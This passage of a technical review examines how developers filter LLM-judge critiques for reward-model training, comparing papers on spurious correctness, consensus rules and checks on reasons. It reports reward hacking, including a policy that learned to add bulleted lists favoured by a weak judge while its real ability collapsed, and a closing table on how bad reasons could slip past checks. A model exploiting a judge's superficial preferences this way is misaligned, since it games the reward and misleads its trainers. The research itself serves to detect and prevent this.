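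The low scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are surprising for such strong models and may be partly due to the grading. All four models gave the same "wrong" answer to six GPQA questions, but Liu found that two of these were correct and only differed in format. In a third case, the models gave an energy per mole when the reference expected the same quantity per gram. The other three looked like real shared mistakes, such as a flawed assumption that led every model to the same wrong number in a physics problem. No agreement threshold can remove such shared mistakes, because all the models agree.

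### Agreement on a ranking

Judges seldom produce identical rankings when they rank many answers at once, so requiring complete agreement would discard almost everything. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for the longest part of a ranking that most judges support. Their reward model ranks answers according to a written principle, such as a preference for concise language. Four models from different companies supplied the training labels by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and ranking the whole list.

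For each judge's ranking, the algorithm finds the longest sequence of answers whose order enough judges support, for example three out of four. The answers don't have to be adjacent in the ranking. A judge supports placing A above B if it gave A at least as high a score, so a tie counts as support. The algorithm keeps the longest sequence it finds for any judge, then adds the missing answers at the end in that judge's order. It also keeps that judge's scores for every answer.

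Suppose all four judges rank A first and B second, but two put C above D and two put D above C. The longest sequence with enough support has three answers, such as A, B, C. If that sequence came from a judge who preferred C to D, the algorithm adds D at the end. The final ranking then puts C above D, though only two judges support that order. A stricter version would leave D out, or train only on the pairs with enough support.

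The paper says that enough judges support the order of every pair in the sequence, but its pseudocode checks only neighbouring answers, which is a weaker condition. For example, three of four judges can prefer A to B, and three can prefer B to C, while only two prefer A to C. A developer who wants support for every pair would also have to check the pairs that aren't neighbours.

The researchers had two people check each consensus ranking for their benchmark and kept only the rankings that both accepted. The two agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance) of 0.57. If they accepted rankings at similar rates, these figures imply that both accepted about 79%. The training set of about 4,000 rankings came from a similar process without the human check, so perhaps a fifth of those rankings would have failed it.

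Despite this, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.4% on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, compared with 75.0% for its base model. But none of the paper's ablations replaces the consensus with a single judge's rankings, so the agreement rule's contribution is unknown.

### What disagreement can mean

Consensus filtering treats disagreement as a sign of bad data, but a correct label for an item on which competent judges disagree may improve the reward model more than a label on which they all agree. Query by committee, an older method for choosing training data, is based on this idea and sends items on which a group of models disagree to a human for labelling.

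Some of these items have a clear answer that only a minority of the judges find. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while the majority was right on 84.3%. Kallem (2026) trained a small model in *Learning to Trust the Crowd* to predict which of three language models to trust, using features such as the similarity of their answers and each model's past accuracy. This method was 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote. The study is small, with 200 test questions from each of four benchmarks, and the method needs labelled questions for training.

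Consulting more judges only when the first ones disagree takes less compute than always using the full panel. Liu ran two models on every problem and added two more when their answers differed. This matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 model runs per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA, where the first two models disagreed 70% of the time. In a critique filter, the extra judges would recover some of the items on which the first two disagreed, but the filter would still miss errors that the first two shared.

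Other items have no single right verdict. Two people can reasonably disagree about which of two poems is better, and a split among judges may reflect this. If the developer discards all such pairs, the reward model is trained only on clear preferences and may become too confident about close ones. The developer could instead train on the share of votes for each answer, but correlated judges can be unanimous where people are divided, so their votes aren't a reliable estimate of human opinion.

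To find out which kind of disagreement is more common, a developer can have several people independently label a sample of the items the judges disagree on. If the people mostly agree, the items are hard for the judges and worth labelling. If the people are also divided, adding another judge won't resolve the disagreement, and any single verdict would be misleading.

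## How often a correct verdict rests on bad reasons

The number of critiques with bad reasons that pass a filter depends on the judge's rate of spurious correctness, which is the share of its correct verdicts on a data set that rest on bad reasons. If the labels are accurate, an outcome filter keeps every critique with a correct verdict and no others, so a rate of 30% means that 30% of the remaining critiques are unsound.

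A published rate is only a rough guide to the rate for other judges, prompts and data sets. The estimate also assumes that the developer keeps every critique that passes. In the earlier example with eight critiques per pair, keeping only one per pair raised the share of unsound critiques from 26% to 40%.

Three papers from early 2026 measured how often judges give bad reasons. Each compared critiques with reference reasons, so the results depend on who wrote the reference reasons and how closely a critique had to match them.

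### Comparison with human critiques

HelpSteer3 is a collection of answer pairs for which people recorded both a preference and their reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used its validation set to compare judges' critiques with the human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the key arguments in both critiques, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own, and counted the matches. Two arguments matched only if they made the same point about the same answer.

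The similarity score is F1, which combines the share of the judge's key arguments that match human arguments and the share of human arguments that the judge found. In their training experiments, the researchers treated a critique as sound if its F1 was above 0.5, and they probably used the same cut-off here.

In one of the paper's examples, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers answer A, but its reason is that both answers are factually correct and A is better structured. The human critique points to historical errors in answer B. An outcome filter would keep the judge's critique.

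The share of correct verdicts based on flawed critiques was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter judge from RM-R1, a family of openly available generative reward models.

These figures are probably shares of correct verdicts rather than of all items, though the wording is ambiguous. The paper later describes the same quantity as the probability of a flawed critique given a correct verdict. Its introduction also puts the share of correct predictions with flawed critiques at 20–30%. Gemini's rate is within that range, and the other two are above it. If the figures were shares of all items, the rates among correct verdicts would be about 32%, 42% and 68%, all above the range.

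These rates also test the earlier assumption that an unsound critique is equally likely to reach either of two answers. Under that assumption, a judge with accuracy A would have a spurious correctness rate of 1/A − 1. The last column below shows how often unsound critiques reached the correct verdict, assuming every critique with a wrong verdict was unsound.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Rate if unsound critiques guess | Measured rate | Unsound critiques with a correct verdict |
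|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 24% | 34% | 58% |
| RM-R1, 7B | 65% | 54% | 44% | 45% |

The last column is close to 50% for all three, so guessing is a reasonable first approximation, though it differs from the measured rate by 4 to 10 points.

Treating every critique with a wrong verdict as unsound relies on the paper's finding that such critiques are almost always unsound. If that's right, an outcome filter with accurate labels discards very few sound critiques. But the finding is partly a result of judging critiques by whether they match human ones. The human critiques mostly argue for the labelled answer, so a critique that argues for the other answer is unlikely to match them, even if it makes a reasonable case.

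In the paper's test on MATH-500, by contrast, correct answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning. This is expected from the earlier arithmetic, because the test used solutions with open-ended answers instead of critiques with two-way verdicts. The grader, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, may also have missed some flaws, since language models overlooked many flawed solutions in the study by Rao and colleagues.

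### Similar accuracy, different reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested many more judges and explicitly defined the rate as the share of correct verdicts that rest on bad reasons. Gemini 3 Pro checked the reasons by identifying the decisive factors in a reference critique, such as a factual error, and looking for them in the judge's critique. The judge's critique failed if it missed them, invented problems, or made only a vague claim, such as that one answer was more detailed.

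Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference critiques. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of three human annotators into one critique. The other two test sets, RewardBench2 and PPE-Preference, have only labels, so Lai and colleagues gave the model the preferred answer and asked it to explain why that answer was better.

The table shows some of the results. RRM-32B is a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B are general models used as judges.

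| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench2 | Spurious correctness, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
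| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than 5 points among these judges, but spurious correctness varies by more than 50 points. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 critiques each from Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B and filters them with the HelpSteer3 labels. About 741 of Qwen3-14B's critiques would pass, including 296 with bad reasons. About 747 of RRM-32B's would pass, including 441 with bad reasons. The retention rates are almost identical, so the developer could not tell from them that more of RRM-32B's passing critiques have bad reasons.

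Guessing can't explain how often RRM-32B's correct verdicts rest on bad reasons. The rate would be only 34% for a judge with the same accuracy that guessed whenever its reasons were bad. When RRM-32B's reasons are bad, its verdict is still right about 64% of the time, close to the 70% in the earlier example of a judge that makes up its reasons.

Longer reasoning before the verdict usually helped. The thinking versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lower rates of correct verdicts resting on bad reasons than the standard versions, but the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher rate on all three test sets. Every judge did better on RewardBench2 than on HelpSteer3, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one set of answers applies to another.

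### Training a model against each judge

To test whether the difference matters in practice, Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as reward models in reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the language model being trained, was Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The policy received a reward of 1 if the reward model preferred its answer and −1 otherwise.

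The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding, and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The paper's explanation is that the policy learned to exploit superficial features that RRM-32B favoured. In one of its examples, a user froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic answer, but only because it contains a bulleted list. Training against such a judge could teach a policy to add lists without making its answers more sympathetic.

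Since the reward depends only on the verdict, bad reasons can harm the policy only by leading to wrong verdicts. This could happen if a judge relies on a superficial feature that correlates with quality in the benchmark but stops doing so once the policy has learned to produce it. Measuring each judge's accuracy on answers generated during training would test this directly.

The comparison shows that judges with almost equal benchmark accuracy can differ greatly in quality as reward models. It doesn't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, because it covers only two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which also differ in size and training, and Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the policy.

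Lai and colleagues also correlated the benchmark scores of more reward models with the average score of the policies trained against them. Policy performance correlated only weakly with label accuracy but very strongly with the share of all items on which a judge had both the correct verdict and matching reasons.

RRM-32B accounts for much of this contrast. The published correlations fit a set of seven models, and the table shows the correlations recalculated without RRM-32B.

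| Score correlated with policy performance | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, as published | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Correct verdict, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Correct verdict and matching reasons, as published | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Correct verdict and matching reasons, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Matching reasons are still the better predictor on every test set, but by a much smaller margin. Six models is also a very small sample, and all are versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B.

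The paper gives the RRM-32B policy's scores only in a chart, but the published correlations imply an average of about 54.8. The policy scored 53.9 before training and 59.1 after training with Qwen3-14B. Training with RRM-32B therefore seems to have raised the score by only about 0.9 points, compared with 5.2 for Qwen3-14B, unless 54.8 comes from a checkpoint before the collapse.

The same paper has a cleaner comparison, between Qwen3-14B and a version that Lai and colleagues trained further with a reward for correct verdicts alone. On HelpSteer3, the further training raised the judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% and its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained against the retrained judge averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 for the original. The extra 7 points of spurious correctness did no visible harm here, though the higher accuracy may have made up for it.

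### Counting individual reasons

A judge can also find one decisive reason and miss several others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how completely judges recover the reasons people give. They had GPT-5 split the human comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into atomic reasons, each a single specific criticism, and drop vague remarks. Each pair had three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4. The researchers checked 93 of the lists by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

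Each judge listed its five main reasons before giving a verdict. A second model scored how well those reasons covered each human reason, from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a single broad remark couldn't earn credit several times. The judge's rationale consistency is the total score for each pair divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all pairs.

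In one pair, a user wants advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the message that people should play in advance. The annotators preferred answer B and gave four reasons:

- Answer A leaves out the app's name.
- Answer A exceeds the character limit.
- Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 recovered three of the four reasons, for a score of 75%. o3-mini scored 0%. It praised B's emoji and the heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters, but it didn't check the length of either answer.

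This pattern held across the whole test, where o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash similarly matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but scored well below it on rationale consistency. Even the best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on that measure.

Rationale consistency is useful for comparing judges but can't estimate how many unsound critiques pass a filter. The average includes pairs with wrong verdicts, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of correct verdicts rest on bad reasons. Sound critiques can also score low. A judge that names one decisive flaw out of four scores only 0.25, and in the advertising example a full score requires criticizing the better answer.

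Measuring consistency can show whether a judge's reasons improve or deteriorate during training. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge with a reward only for correct verdicts, its consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on a separate set of creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. A developer who repeatedly filters critiques by outcome and trains on the ones that remain could see a similar decline, because that procedure also selects only for correct verdicts.

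### How far to trust the rates

On HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a spurious correctness rate of 26.1% in one paper and 12.4% in the other. The higher rate comes from the paper in which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own critiques, so lenient self-grading doesn't explain the gap.

Different matching rules probably explain part of the difference between the papers' rates. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* treats a fatal error as the only human argument if the human critique identifies one. A judge that finds the error but adds two other key arguments gets an F1 of exactly 0.5 and fails, because the cut-off requires more than 0.5. Under Lai and colleagues' rule, the same critique would pass as long as the additions were true. The ranking of judges within each paper is therefore more reliable than the rates.

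Gemini 3 Pro's very low rates need particular caution, because the model wrote the references and graded the critiques as well as ranking first. On PPE-Preference, its verdicts matched only 62.7% of the labels, fewer than Qwen3-14B's, yet just 1.6% of its correct verdicts failed the check. Human preferences are noisy, so some of those matches must have been luck. But the references on this test set are Gemini 3 Pro's own explanations of the answers the labels favour, so when its verdict happens to match an arbitrary label, its reasons will probably match the reference too.

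The references for HelpSteer3 are less circular because they draw on human comments. Lai and colleagues also checked the grading there by having human annotators compare 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques with the references, all from pairs on which Qwen3-14B's verdict was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's grades had an F1 of 0.90 against the annotators' decisions. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro can tell whether another model's critique matches a reference, but it doesn't show that the references are right or that Gemini 3 Pro grades its own critiques as strictly as those of other models.

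The other paper's check is more direct, because the researchers labelled 49 critiques according to whether they correctly identified problems in the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 91.8% of these labels when it compared key arguments with the human critique, and with 73.5% when it judged the critique without a reference. GPT-4o mini agreed with 26.5% without a reference, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

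The grader was correct on 45 of 49 items (91.8%), so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. If it makes mistakes equally often on sound and unsound critiques, a measured rate of 26% corresponds to a true rate of about 21%.

The mistakes may not be so evenly spread. A grader that approved everything would score 26.5%, as GPT-4o mini did, if only 13 of the 49 critiques were sound. If so, and if Gemini's four mistakes were all rejections of sound critiques, Gemini would have rejected 31% of the sound ones. That would be enough to produce a measured rate of 26% without any spurious correctness. This is an extreme case, but 49 items are too few to rule it out.

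All these measurements can also reject valid reasons that are missing from the reference. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) objects that a critique can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims. In the train example, suppose the reference says that answer B added 15 minutes when it should have subtracted them. Another critique might say that 2 hours 15 minutes after 14:50 is 17:05, which isn't the arrival time. This proves that B is wrong, but a strict grader could reject the critique because it doesn't locate the mistake.

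In one case from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a valid point was dropped from the reference list. A user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the splitting step removed this as irrelevant to the quality of the answers. GPT-5 then criticised answer A for turning to Geoffrey Howe instead of Douglas Hurd, which was reasonable but no longer matched anything on the list. This didn't lower its score, because rationale consistency doesn't penalise extra reasons. The F1 version that Li and colleagues use would have lowered it, because it counts unmatched reasons against the judge.

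Lai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it more theoretical than practical, because the strongest models have very low rates of spurious correctness. They infer that good judges tend to arrive at the same reasons. The low rates do limit how much the problem can matter. Even if valid alternatives caused all of GPT-5's failures on HelpSteer3, they would account for only 11.7% of its correct verdicts. Unless weaker judges find valid alternatives far more often, most of RRM-32B's 59.0% must come from bad reasons. But strong models may also agree because they share habits and mistakes, and one of them wrote the reference used here.

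Wang and colleagues tested whether their results depend on the grader or the annotators. Two graders, one much stronger than the other, gave the judges almost identical average scores (R² = 0.98). On 207 pairs of creative writing with different annotators, the ranking of judges was similar (rank correlation 0.85). These checks support comparisons between judges but are weaker evidence about single critiques, since two graders can agree on an average while disagreeing about many individual items.

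People can avoid the problem with references by directly judging the reasons in critiques that pass a filter. In the small samples from *Critique to Verify* described earlier, human readers found inaccurate content in 20% to 23% of these critiques. This range falls between the two rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the judges and data were different.

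## Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

An outcome filter keeps any critique with a correct verdict, even if its reasons are wrong, so a developer who also wants sound reasons needs a second check. The developer can compare the reasons with a reference, ask a judge whether they are valid, or test whether the critique helps a model fix a flawed answer.

One of the earlier critiques of the train problem picked the right answer, A, but claimed that answer B had misread the departure time as 14:20. A human critique of the same pair would say that B added 15 minutes when it should have subtracted them. The two critiques have no reasons in common, so a developer who compared them would drop the model's critique. To catch the error without seeing the human critique, a judge would have to notice that B's working uses 14:50. A model that used the false critique to repair B would look for a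 mistake that isn't there.

Most of the evidence on these checks comes from reinforcement learning, where the check sets a reward during training. Among the methods below, only those in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) have been tested as data filters in published work. Results from one use may not carry over to the other. A model in training keeps adjusting its critiques to earn more reward, so it can learn to exploit the check. A filter applied once to critiques from a fixed model avoids that problem, but it can only select from the reasons the model already gives.

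### Comparing reasons with a reference

The reference-based methods differ mainly in how they reward a correct verdict whose reasons don't match the reference. RM-NLHF, the method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gives a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and 1 + λ for a correct one whose key arguments also match the human critique with an F1 above 0.5, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, is stricter and gives a reward of 1 only if both the verdict and the reasons pass.

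Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards:

reward = R_outcome × R_rationale

R_outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale depends on how many of the judge's listed reasons match human reasons and how early the matches appear. For each match, the researchers calculate the fraction of the judge's reasons that match, up to and including that one. They add these fractions and divide by the number of human reasons. Suppose people gave four reasons, and only the judge's first and third reasons match. The fractions are 1 and 2/3, so R_rationale is about 0.42. If only the second and fourth matched, it would be 0.25.

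| Critique | Outcome reward | RM-NLHF | R-Align | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, matching reasons | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 | Up to 1 |
| Correct verdict, no matching reasons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Align's rule can be used directly as a filter that drops any critique failing either test. RM-NLHF's reward is closer to a ranking, which a developer could use to choose among several critiques of the same pair.

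Rewarding reasons also helps on easy pairs. The training algorithm in RM-NLHF compares several critiques of the same pair. If all of them have the correct verdict, they all get the same outcome reward and the model learns nothing from the pair. A reward for reasons can still separate the better critiques from the worse ones.

### Gains over outcome-only training

Each paper includes a second judge trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct verdicts. The table compares the accuracy of the two judges' verdicts.

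| Method and size of judge | Test | Outcome reward only | With a reward for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, 7B | Average of seven tests | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| R-Align, 14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| R-Align, 14B | RewardBench2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| R-Align, 14B | PPE-Preference | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, 14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, 14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
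| Wang and colleagues, 30B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 30B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8%, but the seven scores average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The largest gains in the table are on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. A judge can seldom pick the right answer to such questions by style, so it makes sense that learning to check the content would help most there.

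R-Align improved the judges' reasons more than their verdicts. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge had a spurious correctness rate of 46.9% with outcome-only training and 29.2% with R-Align. If each version wrote 1,000 critiques, an outcome filter would keep about 354 with bad reasons from the first and 223 from the second. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rate was 44.6% with outcome-only training and 34.6% with R-Align.

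Some of that improvement may come from learning to write like Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference critiques for both training and testing and also graded the test. The policies trained against these judges provide more independent evidence. Their average score on eight tests was 61.7 with the 14-billion-parameter R-Align judge and 59.4 with the outcome-only judge. With the smaller judges, the averages were 59.7 for R-Align and 57.6 for outcome-only. But the policy trained with the smaller R-Align judge scored lower on an instruction-following test, at 26.9 compared with 30.3 for the outcome-only version.

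Wang and colleagues used reasons written by humans, which avoids having one model both write the reference reasons and grade against them. Their reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.37, whereas outcome-only training had lowered it. On creative writing, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, which suggests that the improvement in reasoning mostly applied to data like the training set.

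The outcome check is still necessary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. RM-NLHF tried giving credit for matching reasons even when the verdict was wrong, and the average score fell by 0.6 points.

### Extending a small set of human critiques

Human critiques cover only part of most training sets. In the RM-NLHF experiments, 36,255 of 164,062 pairs had them. Rewarding reasons on those pairs and only verdicts on the rest did worse than rewarding only verdicts everywhere, which RM-NLHF attributes to conflicting reward signals.

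Their alternative is MetaRM, a copy of the judge whose last layer outputs a single number. It learns from the pairs with human critiques to predict the reward that a new critique would earn. On other pairs, a critique with a correct verdict earns

1 + max(0, M − 1)

where M is MetaRM's prediction. A prediction of 1.3 therefore adds 0.3 to the reward, while a prediction below 1 adds nothing.

A fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate as the judge's writing changes during training, so the researchers kept updating it on the judge's new critiques of pairs that also had human critiques. In a smaller experiment, half the pairs had human critiques, and the researchers compared three rewards for the other half. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests.

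| Reward on pairs without human critiques | Qwen judge, 7B | Llama judge, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Fixed MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |

A developer filtering critiques from one fixed model wouldn't need to keep updating MetaRM, because the model's writing wouldn't change. MetaRM would then be a fairly simple second filter, but the paper tests it only as a reward.

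A single number doesn't show what is wrong with a critique. Li and colleagues preserve more of the information in human critiques with EnGRICH, which turns them into lists of keypoints that a good critique should cover. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, writes the first lists from human critiques. A smaller model then learns to write similar lists from only the question and the two answers, so it can handle pairs that have no human critiques. A verifier model marks whether a critique covers each keypoint correctly, misses it or gets it wrong.

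If m keypoints are correct, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A wrong keypoint counts against a critique twice as much as a missing one. With two correct keypoints, one missing and one wrong, q is 4/7, or about 0.57. A critique with a correct verdict gets 1 + λq, and one with a wrong verdict gets 0.

EnGRICH also uses the keypoints when every sampled critique of a pair has the wrong verdict. The judge is given the keypoints that one of these critiques missed or got wrong, but not the correct verdict, and rewrites the critique. If the new verdict is correct, the new critique replaces the old one. The judge can then learn from a pair that would otherwise provide no training signal.

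Li and colleagues reran two of the earlier methods on their own training data for comparison. The table again shows average accuracy on seven tests, but the set of tests is different.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The reruns may understate how well the older methods work. Wang and colleagues' method could use only the fifth of the pairs that had human critiques, and researchers have less reason to tune competing methods than their own. Still, both older methods did slightly worse than outcome-only training on the larger model, so some ways of rewarding reasons may not help.

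Whether EnGRICH helps seems to depend on the quality of its keypoints. Its keypoint generator keeps learning alongside the judge. On pairs without human critiques, the generator gets a higher reward when critiques with correct verdicts score higher on its keypoints than critiques with wrong ones. When Li and colleagues froze the generator after its initial training, the larger judge's average fell to 66.7%, below the 67.4% from outcome-only training. When they used keypoints only on the pairs with human critiques, the average was also 67.4%.

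A keypoint can predict the verdict without explaining it. For example, if annotators usually prefer longer answers, "answer A is more detailed" could become a rewarded keypoint. A developer building a filter from this method should train the generator on pairs like those to be filtered, then compare its keypoints with human critiques held out from training.

With the full method, 17.1% of the larger judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% without the reward for keypoints. GPT-5.5 graded the critiques by comparing them with human ones.

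### Judging reasons without a reference

A judge can assess a critique without a human critique as a reference, so this check can be used on any data, but it is much less accurate. In the earlier check on 49 hand-labelled critiques from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 92% with a human critique and 73% without one. GPT-5 mini's was 86% and 49%. Having a human critique made more difference than using the stronger model, since GPT-5 mini with one was more accurate than Gemini without one.

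In the earlier two-answer example, 770 critiques passed the outcome filter, of which 570 were sound and 200 were not. The table shows the result of using each grader as a second filter on those 770, assuming the grader is equally accurate on sound and unsound critiques.

| Second filter | Critiques kept | Sound among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini, no reference | 381 | 73% |
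| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no reference | 472 | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini, human critique | 517 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, human critique | 540 | 97% |

Without a reference, GPT-5 mini would discard half of the data and leave the rest no better. Gemini's result looks useful but may be too optimistic. In the extreme case described earlier, where only 13 of the 49 critiques were sound, a grader that rejected everything would also be right 73% of the time. Before using a judge as a filter, a developer should measure separately how often it accepts sound critiques and how often it accepts unsound ones.

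Giving the judge other critiques to compare may help. Lan and colleagues had four models criticise the same answer, each listing separate flaws. GPT-4 read all four lists, placed every point in one of seven quality categories, and combined the accurate points into a final critique. It corrected or left out the rest. This procedure can keep a good reason from a critique that also contains a bad one, unlike a filter on whole critiques.

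The combined critiques became training data, so this is a test of data filtering. A model trained on them scored 5.17 out of 10 for critique quality, compared with 5.07 for a model trained on GPT-4's critiques alone. The difference is small, and it could come from combining four models' ideas rather than from removing bad ones. GPT-4 also graded the results.

### Testing whether a critique helps repair an answer

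A critique that correctly identifies a mistake should make the mistake easier to fix. One way to check a critique without reference reasons is therefore to have a model revise the answer using the critique and see whether the answer improves.

Lan and colleagues used this check to filter pairs of critiques. GPT-4 had already rated one critique in each pair higher, but the researchers expected some of these ratings to be wrong. For each critique, four 7-billion-parameter models wrote eight revisions apiece, for a total of 32. A reward model scored the revisions, except in mathematics, where a program checked the final answer. The researchers kept a pair only if the higher-rated critique also led to better revisions on average.

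Filtering left 19,700 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on them to recognise better critiques, then used it to improve a 7-billion-parameter critic through reinforcement learning. They repeated the training with unfiltered pairs.

| Training of the critic | Critique quality, out of 10 | Revision quality, out of 10 | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.71 | 5.78 | 0.58 |
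| With unfiltered pairs | 4.84 | 5.99 | 0.63 |
| With filtered pairs | 6.07 | 6.33 | 0.63 |

Training improved the critiques with the filter but made them worse without it. This is the clearest evidence that a check on reasons can work as a data filter, although it comes from 2024 models and a single comparison. The filter made almost no difference to how well the critic's scores for answers matched human scores, which isn't surprising, since the pairs contained lists of flaws but no final scores.

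Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, used repair as a reward instead. Their model solves a mathematics problem, criticises its solution, and then writes several corrections. The critique earns

m/n + h

where n is the number of corrections and m is the number with the correct final answer. The penalty h is −1 if hand-written rules detect an invented claim in the critique, and 0 otherwise. If six of eight corrections are right, the critique earns 0.75, or −0.25 with the penalty.

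After this training, two 7-billion-parameter models averaged 68.8% and 78.4% accuracy on four mathematics tests, compared with 63.4% and 74.8% for the best competing method. These figures measure the final corrected answers, and the training also rewarded the original solutions and the corrections, so the figures don't show how much the critiques improved.

The ratio m/n also depends on the correcting model's own ability. If the model fixes an answer five times out of eight without a critique, fixing it six times out of eight with one is weak evidence that the critique helped. A developer should measure the success rate without a critique and keep only critiques that clearly raise it.

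Eight corrections per critique are usually too few to tell which of two critiques is more useful. Suppose two critiques are equally useful and each leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. With eight corrections each, their results will differ by at least two successes, or 25 percentage points, about 44% of the time. With 32 corrections each, a gap that large occurs only about 6% of the time.

Another problem is that a helpful critic isn't necessarily a good judge. *Critique-RL*, an ICLR 2026 paper, found that rewarding a critic based on later corrections made its critiques more helpful but didn't make it good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

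Suppose a critique claims that a correct solution contains an error. A capable model may recheck the work and keep its answer in seven of eight attempts, so the false critique scores 0.875. An accurate critique of a difficult problem might score only 0.25 because the model struggles to solve the problem even with help.

This is a smaller problem when the repair check follows an outcome filter, which has already removed critiques with wrong verdicts. The repair check then only has to compare the reasons in the remaining critiques. It is still of little use for judging a critique that correctly approves an answer, because there is nothing to repair.

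### Cost, coverage and ways to game the checks

The table assumes that an outcome filter has already run.

| Second check | Extra work | Where it works | How a bad reason could pass | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a human critique | One model call per critique | Pairs with human critiques | The critique lists many reasons and some match | Reward only |
| MetaRM | One scoring run per critique | Labelled pairs similar to those with human critiques | The critique resembles ones that earned high scores | Reward only |
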